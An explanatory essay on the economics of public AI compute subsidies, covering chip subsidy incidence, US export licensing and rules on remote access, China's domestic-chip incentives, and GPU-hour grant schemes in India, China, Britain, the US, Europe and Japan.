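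If a chip costs $30,000, a $3,000 subsidy raises its price to $32,500, so buyers save only $500 per chip and buy 1.7% more. If they were buying a million chips before, the government spends about $3.05 billion to add 17,000, or roughly $183,000 per additional chip. The table shows the results for other supply elasticities, keeping *e* at 1.

| Supply elasticity (*h*) | Share of the subsidy that sellers keep | Public cost per additional chip |
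|---|---|---|
| 0 (output is fixed) | 100% | No additional chips |
| 0.2 | 83% | about $183,000 |
| 1 | 50% | about $63,000 |
| 4 | 20% | about $40,500 |

These elasticities are illustrations, not estimates. Supply usually responds more over time because a new chip factory takes years to build, so the first row is more accurate for this month and the last may be more accurate in a decade.

The formula also assumes many competing sellers. A single seller with a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per chip would raise its price by half the subsidy, even if it could make unlimited chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, has competitors but also very high margins. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, a margin of 56%. Such a company can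 probably keep some of a subsidy even without a shortage.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found the same problem in research funding. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists hardly changes in the short run. Using American survey data on pay, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that treated all the extra spending as extra research could therefore be 30% to 50% too high. Laboratories without federal money also had to match the higher salaries, so public funding probably displaced some of their work.

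### When only a few buyers get the subsidy

Most countries' AI subsidies are too small to affect the world price of chips. If subsidised buyers make a share *w* of all purchases, the price rises by only *w* × *s* × *e*/(*e* + *h*). Suppose the same $3,000 subsidy goes only to universities that buy 1% of the million chips. The price rises by $25, so the universities keep almost all the money and buy about 990 more chips.

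But manufacturers make only about 170 more. The other 820 or so are chips that other buyers give up because of the higher price. A $25 increase barely affects each buyer, but there are so many buyers that their small cuts make up five-sixths of what the universities gain. A government may be happy with this if it wants universities to have the chips and the buyers who lose out are foreign companies. However, it can't claim to have added 990 chips to the world's AI computing, and if the losers include its own start-ups, it has partly paid to move chips from one domestic user to another.

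Both calculations assume that price decides who gets the chips. If a supplier instead sells at a fixed list price and chooses its customers, or a government decides who may buy, a subsidy does not increase a firm's allocation. A firm allowed to buy 1,000 chips will buy 1,000 with or without a subsidy and keep the money. A firm without permission can spend the subsidy only on the black market, where most of it will go to smugglers.

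### China's shortage in late 2026

In China, AI chips are scarce, public subsidies are large, and two governments restrict what Chinese firms may buy. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Tom's Hardware) put China's total supply of AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about 1 million made overseas, with demand far above 5 million. Huawei was expected to supply about 1.6 million, Alibaba and Baidu together about 1 million, and Cambricon 300,000. Demand could more than double in 2027.

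Chips vary so much in what they can do that advanced capacity can be short while weaker Chinese data centres stand idle, and a count of chips would not show this. Of the chips in wide use abroad that Chinese firms want, Nvidia's B300 is the most powerful, but the United States forbids Nvidia to sell it to China. A rack of B300s costs about $600,000 internationally, but one reportedly sold in China for about $2.8 million in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. The buyer paid the extra $2.2 million mostly to have the chips in China.

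The gap is much smaller for the H200, an older Nvidia chip that the United States has allowed some Chinese firms to buy. In the week to 24 September, SMM, a Chinese price-reporting service, listed eight-chip H200 servers in Shenzhen at about 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000) each. It also listed a batch in Hong Kong, not for delivery to the mainland, at $693,000 or more per server. These were sellers' quotes, not completed sales, and tax may explain part of the difference.

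The Financial Times reported that Nvidia itself had also restricted sales by telling its cloud partners, which buy its chips and rent out their computing power, to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* attributes this to five unnamed people and says Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Nvidia reportedly gave the instruction verbally in the summer of 2026 and applied it only to new contracts. Accounts differ on whether the 51% is a share of services or revenue.

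The effect of such a rule depends on whether a partner can find other customers. Suppose a cloud company in Singapore sells 70 units of computing to Chinese firms and 30 to everyone else. If it can't find new customers, those 30 units have to make up 51% of its sales, so it can sell only about 29 to Chinese firms. Their supply falls by almost 60%, even though the rule seems to allow them nearly half of the company's sales. One provider in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

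### Permission as a form of payment

A government that controls access to scarce chips can attach conditions to that access, as it would to a grant. If a Chinese company could legally buy a B300 rack at the international price, it would save $2.2 million compared with the black market. For that company, a licence would be worth as much as a subsidy covering 79% of the price, but the government would pay nothing. A licence would be worth less as more firms got one, because the black-market price depends on how scarce the racks are.

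The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American licensing system. In January 2026 it began considering applications to send H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. It also added a rule on computing power rented abroad, effective 19 November 2026. The main conditions below come from Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

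| What the licence covers | Conditions in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200s and similar chips for China | Shipments of no more than half the volume sold to US customers for use at home; no loss of supply to Americans; checks on the buyer; independent testing in the US |
| Chips for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned firms large amounts of computing power | Case-by-case review; operators must know who owns their customers; a later change of use needs a new authorisation |
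| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Case-by-case review, except for US-headquartered companies if the exporter reports the transactions each month |

H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China also face a 25% tariff, so the government collects money from the arrangement instead of spending it.

The rule on data centres applies above a combined processing score of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, Nvidia's two main products of the previous generation. BIS counts data centres that share work together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or posts to users. Companies must file for the exemption,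 and BIS will need a way to check that a cluster approved for recommendations isn't also used to train other AI models.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that those that don't could face restrictions on future exports. BIS can't take back a chip that is already running in Malaysia, just as an agency struggles to recover a grant that a firm has spent. But a data centre that has to replace its chips every few years has a strong reason to comply, because losing access to Nvidia's next products would hurt it more than most fines.

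In the five listed countries, these rules steer business toward American cloud companies, which can buy chips without applying for a country licence while local competitors have to wait for one. This advantage is much like a subsidy, even though Congress voted no money for it.

The rule on rented computing may not survive in its current form. BIS had previously told companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider didn't ship anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A court could take that request as a sign that BIS lacked the power to write this rule.

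A second government can also block what the first has permitted, a weakness that cash doesn't have. The United States had approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, but in July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China began issuing its own import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

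By November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips of that generation to China, and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for at most $4,000, which is far too low. Most of the chips in Hong Kong must therefore belong to other sales or not yet have counted as revenue.

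### Paying firms to use Chinese chips

China has used cheap electricity, among other methods, to encourage its technology companies to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic makers. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering data centres up to 50% off their electricity if they used Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* adds that the discount cut the price to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and that cash incentives could cover a data centre's running costs for about a year. These details all come from unnamed sources.

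According to the same report, Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. A company whose work takes 100 million kilowatt-hours a year on Nvidia chips would pay 80 million yuan at the full price of 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The same work on Chinese chips would take 130 to 150 million kilowatt-hours and cost 52 to 60 million yuan at half price, so the discount more than makes up for the extra power.

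But power is a small part of the cost of AI computing. An H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a month's electricity at the full price costs about 5,800 yuan before cooling. In September, SMM quoted rents of 120,000 yuan a month or more for such a server in Guizhou on a five-year contract. Halving the electricity bill would save less than 3% of that rent. A Huawei 910C server rented for about 65,000 yuan a month, so customers were willing to pay nearly twice as much for the Nvidia machine. A company free to choose its chips would be unlikely to switch for a power discount.

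The discount makes more sense as compensation for companies that had already lost their choice of chips. They were under pressure to use Chinese ones, and the discount made complying less expensive. According to The Standard, it came after several technology companies complained to regulators that domestic chips used more power. Local governments then competed to attract their data centres.

The stronger measure is a condition on state funding. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), a Reuters report carried by the Jakarta Post, cites two unnamed sources as saying that new data centres with any state money could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The sources didn't know whether the order applied nationwide.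 One private company's project in the northwest, which had planned to use Nvidia chips, was reportedly put on hold.

Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so a condition triggered by any amount affects most of them, even those with small grants. A company that accepted 5 million yuan toward a 500 million yuan building might have to replace all its planned chips. It would have agreed to the grant before it knew about the condition, as Intel did in the United States. The order appears to conflict with the trade rule against tying subsidies to domestic goods, although a challenge would take years.

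China reportedly considered using permission to buy American chips in a similar way. In January 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that officials were considering whether to make companies buy Chinese chips in some ratio to the H200s they imported. Suppose a company values the right to import an H200 at 200,000 yuan above its price, and would lose 150,000 yuan by buying a Chinese chip it doesn't want. It would accept a ratio of one to one, and Huawei would gain a customer without the government spending anything.

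Incidence has different implications here, because Beijing wants its chipmakers to benefit. If a discount for using Huawei's chips lets Huawei raise its prices, the money pays for engineers and factories that China wants anyway. A Canadian subsidy that raises Nvidia's profits brings Canada no such benefit. In the short run, though, American restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips China can make, so *h* is low. The discount adds few chips and mostly determines which firms get the existing ones.

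Nvidia said in late 2025 that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero. American export controls and Chinese pressure both contributed to the drop, so it can't be used to measure how much China's subsidies achieved. Nvidia chips were also still reaching China through unofficial channels.

### What Chinese firms did instead

Companies bought Chinese chips but also looked for ways to keep using Nvidia's. Many rented them abroad, where the conditions on Chinese data centres didn't apply. Tencent made a deal with Oracle, an American cloud company, to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, and ByteDance and Alibaba sought similar long-term leases. Moonshot, a Chinese AI start-up, discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe to answer users' requests.

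This weakened the policy where it mattered most, because a domestic-chip rule can change which chips a data centre in Gansu installs without changing which chips a company uses to train its best model. If companies send their hardest work abroad, Chinese chipmakers also lose the demanding customers who would help them improve. Software adds to the problem, because many companies have written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to adapt it for Huawei's.

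The American rule of 19 November threatens this route too. Moonshot's 8,000 chips and Tencent's 100,000 would both be far above the threshold, so both arrangements would seem to need a licence. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses most applications, the rule may increase Huawei's sales more than China's electricity discounts did. BIS says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the rule is meant to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models. Chinese developers could fall further behind for a few years while Chinese chipmakers gain customers.

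Firms also bought weaker chips that the United States still allowed. Tom's Hardware reported that they had bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 and ordered over 6 million of the new RTX Pro 5500. The price for the largest buyers was around $11,400 each. Nvidia could make perhaps 3 million in 2027, and buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they ordered.

Those orders probably overstate what the companies need. If a buyer expects to get a tenth of its order, it has to order 100,000 cards to receive 10,000. Once other buyers do the same, the share falls to a twentieth and everyone orders more. A government that used order books to judge the shortage, or gave out subsidies in proportion to them, would reward the companies that exaggerated most.

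### When the United States divided up its metal

The American government faced inflated orders in 1942, when its war programmes needed more metal than the country could produce. The War Production Board, which oversaw war industry, had been using priority ratings to tell mills which orders to fill first. But military buyers gave top ratings to far more orders than the mills could fill. If top-rated orders add up to 150 tonnes and the mills produce 100, a third of that tonnage goes unfilled, and the mills can no longer tell from the ratings which orders matter most. Officials created higher ratings, but those soon covered too many orders as well.

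The Controlled Materials Plan replaced this with fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. The Board announced the plan in November 1942 and had it fully in force by July 1943. Each quarter, the Army, the Navy and other agencies submitted estimates of the metal their programmes needed. The Board compared the total with expected supply, cut the requests to fit, and gave each agency an allotment. Agencies divided their allotments among contractors, who passed part of them on to their own suppliers. An order with an allotment number entitled a manufacturer to metal, and an agency couldn't hand out more than it had received.

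Price ceilings kept the mills from charging whatever desperate buyers would pay. Without them, the government would have paid the higher prices through its own contracts. Together, the quotas and ceilings left most of the value of the scarce metal with the users the Board had chosen.

The plan fixed the problem of inflated ratings, but it doesn't account for most of America's wartime production. Munitions output peaked in late 1943, only months after the plan was fully in force, so most of the growth had happened under the older system.

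Chips would be easier to track than steel in some ways. One company designs most of the best AI chips, and a few factories make them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also still lets the president allocate scarce materials for national defence. But the Board divided American metal among programmes that mostly served one customer, the government, with one goal. An office that allocated chips today would have to decide whether 10,000 of them were worth more to OpenAI, a hospital network or a university, and every applicant would know more about its own needs than the officials did. TSMC also makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, where the US government can't directly order production.

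In late 2026 Nvidia was making many of these allocation decisions. Who can train large models depends partly on its reported 51% rule, its choice of which orders to fill, and its list of authorised Asian buyers, which it cut by more than half. Nvidia doesn't have to publish its criteria or hear appeals, and it will naturally favour customers who help its business or keep the US government satisfied.

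### Who has leverage, and for how long

A supplier with more customers than it can serve loses little revenue by dropping one. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the company's newest chips. Nvidia has an interest in reassuring investors, but her argument is sound as long as those customers are waiting. Licensed sales to China of chips from the H200's generation had brought in only about 2% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue.

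The queue for chips gives the American government leverage as well. Nvidia loses little from being refused an export licence when another buyer will take the chip, so it has less reason to resist. A government that offers only money has much less leverage, because a developer short of chips will care more about a promise of earlier delivery than about a discount on its electricity, and will make concessions to whoever can supply the chips.

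If chipmakers build enough capacity to raise *h* from 0.2 to 2, the share of a general subsidy that sellers keep falls from 83% to 33%, so more of the money benefits buyers. If there is no queue for chips, Nvidia loses a sale every time it turns a customer away, and a licence to buy chips is worth little. Nvidia would then lose the $44 billion to $62 billion in Jefferies' forecast, about 10% to 13% of a year's revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

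Customers can also find substitutes before the shortage ends, and using the leverage encourages them to. Each refused licence gives Chinese companies more reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, and they may not switch back if the rules change. Beijing has shown that it will turn away chips its own companies want. An American offer of H200s gives little leverage over a government willing to accept weaker AI models for several years.

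## Granting computing time instead of money

A government can also buy chips, or time on them, and let AI developers use them for free or at a discount. This gives developers a resource they are short of, and the government can cut off access while the work is under way. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) describes schemes ranging from state-owned supercomputers to vouchers for private cloud services. The policymakers and experts interviewed for the paper said that most researchers and start-ups need only a small cluster of chips.

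Programmes usually measure this support in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that most AI runs on.

### From application to renewal

Suppose a start-up asks an agency for 100,000 GPU-hours to train a language model for hospitals. The agency can check this number, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. With 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, that is about 4.2 × 10²² calculations. An Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so the run needs about 29,000 GPU-hours.

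The start-up is therefore asking for more than three times what its final run needs. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since developers run experiments first and some runs fail, but the agency can ask for an explanation. The agency that funded the pump maker could not make a similar check, because it had no formula for how many workers a factory needs.

The agency could grant 60,000 hours in three blocks of 20,000 and require the start-up to begin within 30 days. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, the public register of India's scheme, has columns for similar terms, including the type of chip, the length of the project and the date by which the applicant must start.

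The data centre's scheduling software starts each job, records how many chips it used and for how long, and deducts the hours from the start-up's balance. At the end of each block, a reviewer compares the log with the plan and asks for results, such as the model's test scores. The agency then releases the next block or closes the account.

If the start-up used the first block for something else, the agency has lost 20,000 hours, worth $40,000 at $2 an hour. It can give the remaining 40,000 hours to the next applicant. If it had paid the full $120,000 in cash at the start, it would have needed a clawback to recover the money. The agency's threat to stop is also more believable than it would be with a half-built factory, because the chips are just as useful to someone else. But nobody can store computing time, so the hours the agency takes back are worth something only if another user is ready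 for them.

Granting computing time in short blocks gives the agency more control but makes it harder for recipients to plan their work. The cloud consultant Abhijeet Kate, quoted in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), says that India's seven-day cap on leases creates "real operational risk" for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialised data.

### What usage logs leave out

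A log can record which account ran a job, when, on how many chips, and how much power and memory the job used. A reviewer can often use these records to distinguish a long training run from a chatbot whose workload rises every morning. If the start-up asked for training time and its log shows a daily peak in office hours, the reviewer has good reason to ask about it.

Chips can be busy without doing useful work. The standard utilisation figure for an Nvidia chip is the share of time in which it was running at least one program, so a trivial program that never stops produces a reading of 100%. Power use is a better guide, but multiplying random numbers also uses a lot of power. The agency also can't tell from the log whether the model works or who will benefit from it. To find out, it would have to inspect code and data, and it may not be allowed to see some of that data, such as a hospital's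 patient records.

Metering makes crude cheating easier to detect. But when the computing is free, faking use costs a firm almost nothing, because the government pays for the fake jobs too. By contrast, the owner of a subsidised Chinese van who faked use by driving it in circles had to buy the electricity.

Deadlines for using granted hours give recipients another reason to fake usage. A research group that has fallen behind may run trivial jobs to keep its allocation, and the agency has little reason to look closely if its ministry judges it by how busy the machines are. Letting users return hours without harming their next application would remove much of the temptation.

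### India's cheap GPU-hours

India's scheme relies on private data centres. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹103.7 billion, including ₹45.6 billion (roughly half a billion dollars) for computing, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Providers had signed up more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026.

Competitive bidding saved users about ₹84 per GPU-hour, more than the roughly ₹50 saved by the subsidy. A ministerial answer to India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025), put the average bid at ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, 42% below the market, which implies a market price of about ₹200. A 40% subsidy then brings the user's price down to about ₹70, close to the ₹65 that the government's Press Information Bureau advertised in February 2026. For projects that train foundation models, the government may pay the whole computing bill, according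 to an unnamed source in Outlook Business's *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

The low prices have hurt the providers. Unnamed officials said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that demand in India was too low, so the government would encourage providers to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. In a new round for 10,000 chips, the government would also buy five years of computing time in advance and hand it out as applications came in.

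Running 10,000 chips around the clock for five years gives 438 million GPU-hours. At ₹115 each, they would cost about ₹50 billion, more than the mission's entire computing budget, so the ministry must be planning to buy only part of the time, pay much less or find more money. The purchase would also shift the cost of idle chips from the providers, who bore it under the earlier terms, to the government, which would then have a reason to approve weak applications to fill them.

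The official figures don't show how much computing the money has bought. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours by August. IndiaAI's register already listed ₹13.3 billion of subsidy in May. Dividing the subsidy by the hours gives more than ₹1,400 an hour, twelve times the average bid. The hours probably leave out the largest allocations, or the two totals cover different things.

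Users can also profit by reselling subsidised hours. A user who pays ₹65 and sells at the market price of ₹200 makes ₹135 an hour, or almost ₹10 million a month on 100 chips. India prohibits resale (Davies and Vipra, 2024, *Mapping global approaches to public compute*), but a start-up that runs a customer's model on subsidised chips for a fee does something very similar. Kate says more than 60% of the start-ups requesting access want chips to answer users' requests, and a log would look the same whether the start-up was selling its own product or someone else's.

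### When the subsidised chips free the private ones

A company can use every subsidised chip as promised and still do no more of the work the subsidy was meant to support. Suppose a start-up has 1,000 chips and plans to use 600 for training and 400 for serving customers. The government lends it 600 more for training. The start-up trains on the borrowed chips and uses all 1,000 of its own to serve customers. The log shows 600 chips training an Indian model day and night, but the start-up is doing no more training than it had planned.

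This problem came up in November 2026 with Sarvam, an Indian start-up that had trained a 105-billion-parameter model on subsidised chips. Sarvam then launched Token Factory, a service that offers Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. Critics objected because the IndiaAI Mission is supposed to reduce India's reliance on foreign technology. Sarvam's co-founder replied that the service ran on chips the company had obtained without government support.

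Asianet Newsable's *Govt Finds No Misuse of IndiaAI Mission Support Given to Sarvam AI* quotes S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, as saying he saw no misuse, partly "based on what Sarvam has told us". He added that AI companies need revenue. He may well be right about misuse, because Sarvam might never have trained so large a model at its own expense. But having separate sets of government and private chips doesn't settle the matter, because the ministry would have to know what Sarvam would have done with its private chips if the government had given it none.

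An agency can reduce the problem by asking applicants for their total computing plans with and without the grant, then checking the total later. It can also take a share of the company. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, the government was set to receive 1% to 2% of Sarvam through instruments linked to the computing subsidy. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, regardless of which chips Sarvam had used for its work.

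### Vouchers in Chinese cities

Chinese cities mostly pay part of a company's computing bill and let the company choose its provider. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers covering up to 30% of the cost of renting AI computing power (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more*, 2025). According to Qian, Mehra and Liu's *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2025), Beijing's programme provides 100 million yuan a year, also covering up to 30%, and Shenzhen's provides 500 million, covering up to 50%.

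Individual vouchers are typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, although Zhejiang province has offered up to 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* describes the vouchers as large enough for training small specialised models but not large general-purpose ones.

Because the company pays the rest of the bill, it has less reason to waste computing time. At a 30% subsidy, a trivial job priced at 1,000 yuan still costs the company 700. The weak point is collusion between the company and the data centre. The data centre could issue an invoice for 1 million yuan of computing that never happened, and the two could split the city's 300,000. The city therefore needs the machine's log as well as the invoice, and some assurance that the data centre hasn't faked the log.

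Cities also issue model vouchers, which pay for using an existing AI model. Shanghai set aside 300 million yuan for these and covers up to half of a contract, with a limit of 5 million yuan. Companies can spend the vouchers only on models registered with China's internet regulator, so the subsidy also steers customers toward models the state has approved.

Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, launched a faster version in July 2026. Its platform deducts a subsidy of up to 65% each time a company calls a model, after automatically checking the company's credit and other records. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026) says this saves companies from paying first and waiting for a refund, which should help small firms most. The platform also ties each payment to a recorded call instead of a contract. But instant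 payment leaves no time for a person to notice suspicious use, such as a company sending a model the same question over and over. E-Town plans to add compute vouchers later.

### Public machines in Britain, America, Europe and Japan

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, fully opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government has promised to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030. In the United States, Davies and Vipra report that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from companies. Companies can contribute cloud credits, which cost them less than the list price and introduce researchers to their products.

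The European Union shares the cost of its supercomputers with member states through EuroHPC. By October 2025, EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which combine AI supercomputers with training and technical help. The European Commission's €20 billion fund is meant to support gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Japan's GENIAC programme, which began in 2024, instead helps pay the computing costs of developers it selects in a competition. It backed ten projects in its first round and 24 in its third, in 2025.

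| Programme | Size | What the user pays | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai compute vouchers | 600 million yuan | At least 70% of the rent | Must rent AI computing power |
| Beijing E-Town model vouchers | Not stated | At least 35% | Must operate in E-Town and buy through its platform |
| IndiaAI | Over 45,000 GPUs | About ₹65 an hour; reportedly nothing for foundation models | Approved users; no resale |
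| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in its largest machine | Nothing for approved research | Selection on research merit |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | $110 million, mostly private | Nothing for approved research | Selection on research merit; emphasis on open science |
| EuroHPC and its AI factories | 19 AI factory sites | Nothing for research projects | Based in a participating country; research users publish |
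| Japan's GENIAC | 24 projects in the third round | The part of the cost the state doesn't cover | Selection by competition |

Davies and Vipra found that the most common conditions were to publish openly and to use particular licences, and that governments rarely asked for a share of profits. They worry that large companies could train models on public systems and keep all the value. A publication rule reduces that risk only if it covers what others need to build on the work, such as the model itself, not just a paper about it.

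The published results mostly count activity. India reports 62 prototypes and 20 AI tools in use across public bodies, but doesn't show how many would have existed without the subsidy. Agencies that rank their applicants could find out with the method Howell used on American energy grants. In its first two rounds of foundation-model funding, India chose 12 start-ups from more than 500 proposals, which is too few for firm conclusions, but the hundreds of smaller allocations could support a comparison. Government bodies held 78 of the first 190 projects, and start-ups and small firms held 46, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). An evaluation should therefore look at those groups separately.

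### When a compute subsidy is worth its cost

Qian and colleagues offer a theoretical answer for fine-tuning, using a model in which one provider sells access to an AI model and two competing firms adapt it to a field such as law. Each firm supplies V units of data, which improve its product by V. Fine-tuning costs the provider *c*F × V² in computing, and preparing the data costs the firm *c*V × V². The provider sets its prices, the firms choose how much data to use and then what to charge, and finally consumers decide what to buy.

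The government pays a share *x* of the provider's computing cost. The provider then charges less for fine-tuning, the firms use more data, and consumers get better products. Consumers always gain, but their gain can exceed the public cost only if

*c*F + 2*c*V < *ĉ*,

where *ĉ* is a threshold that depends on how strongly the two firms compete. The share *x* must also stay below a limit.

The cost of preparing data counts twice in the provider's profit because of how the provider sets its price. A firm adds data until the benefit of one more unit, *m*, equals the price of fine-tuning it plus the cost of preparing it, which is 2*c*V × V. The most the provider can charge per unit is therefore *m* − 2*c*V × V. Multiplying this price by V and subtracting the computing cost gives a fine-tuning profit of *m*V − (*c*F + 2*c*V)V². When data is expensive to prepare, the provider has to cut its price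 on every unit to persuade firms to use more.

In the simplest case, where the two firms don't compete, *ĉ* is 1. Take *c*F = 0.2 and *c*V = 0.3, so that the sum is 0.8, and suppose each firm would have 10 customers if it gave away its product without fine-tuning.

| Share of computing cost the government pays | Consumers' gain | Public cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
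| 30% | 15.0 | 13.0 | +2.0 |
| 50% | 32.1 | 31.2 | +0.9 |
| 60% | 44.8 | 46.3 | −1.5 |

A subsidy above about 55% costs more than it yields, because firms fine-tune so much that the government's bill grows faster than the benefit. If *c*F is 0.6 instead, the sum is 1.2 and no subsidy rate yields more than it costs. A 30% subsidy would then cost 8.3 and give consumers only 5.7.

Ministries usually justify compute subsidies by pointing to high computing costs, but in this model high costs make the subsidy a bad buy. It can become worthwhile as chips get cheaper. The provider's profit rises in every case, whereas the two firms can lose when computing is expensive, because they spend more on data and the provider charges them more for each customer request. (One passage in the paper swaps the high-cost and low-cost cases, but the formal result and the abstract agree with the condition above.)

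The test compares the public cost only with consumers' gains. A government that also valued the provider's profit, or research that other firms could copy, would accept higher costs. In the model, the provider can also buy as much computing as it will pay for, which leaves out the shortage that lets chip sellers keep part of a subsidy. A ministry would also have to estimate *c*F and *c*V itself before using the condition.

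### More review for larger allocations

In 2023, an expert review recommended the AI Research Resource that Britain later built, but said little about how the government should oversee its use. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Cambridge University and OpenAI objected in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues). They proposed tiered access, under which users who want more computing would have to demonstrate responsible use or let outsiders review their systems.

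A programme might give any eligible applicant up to 10,000 GPU-hours after a basic check, require a written safety plan for requests up to 1 million, and require an external review above that. Because the requirements jump at each threshold, a company that wanted 1.2 million hours could avoid the review by having three affiliates request 400,000 each. The agency would have to add up requests from linked applicants, as the American export rule does with data centres that share work.

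Some programmes already treat large requests differently. India gives them additional review, and EuroHPC had a separate class in 2025 for AI projects that needed more than 50,000 GPU-hours. These programmes could add safety questions to their reviews without creating a new institution, although the reviewers would need different skills.

The proposal's reach depends on whether the developers of the most capable models want public computing. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it released in July 2024. Leading developers now rarely publish such figures, but 100,000 chips running for 90 days, or 216 million GPU-hours, is a plausible and probably cautious guess for a frontier training run in late 2026. The next table compares public allocations with a run of that size. It ignores differences between chips and converts money to computing time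 at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Public allocation | GPU-hours | Share of the frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| A $200,000 Chinese voucher | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| One South Korean contest team, 1,000 chips for six months | 4.4 million | 2% |
| All the hours India reported by August 2026 | 9.3 million | 4% |
| Isambard-AI, every chip for a year | 48 million | 22% |
| The whole US pilot, if it all bought computing | 55 million | 25% |
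| One European gigafactory, every chip for a year | 876 million | About four runs |

Isambard-AI would need four and a half years to complete the run, even with no other users. A year of its time would be worth about $95 million, roughly half a day's revenue for OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither company would accept an unwelcome review in exchange for that. A gigafactory could handle the run in 90 days, but only by turning away all other users, and its private investors would probably prefer to sell the time without extra conditions.

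Besides tiers, Whittlestone and colleagues suggested that companies report very large private training runs, and perhaps later apply for licences, and that cloud providers check who their largest customers are. These measures could reach frontier developers, but making them mandatory would require a law.

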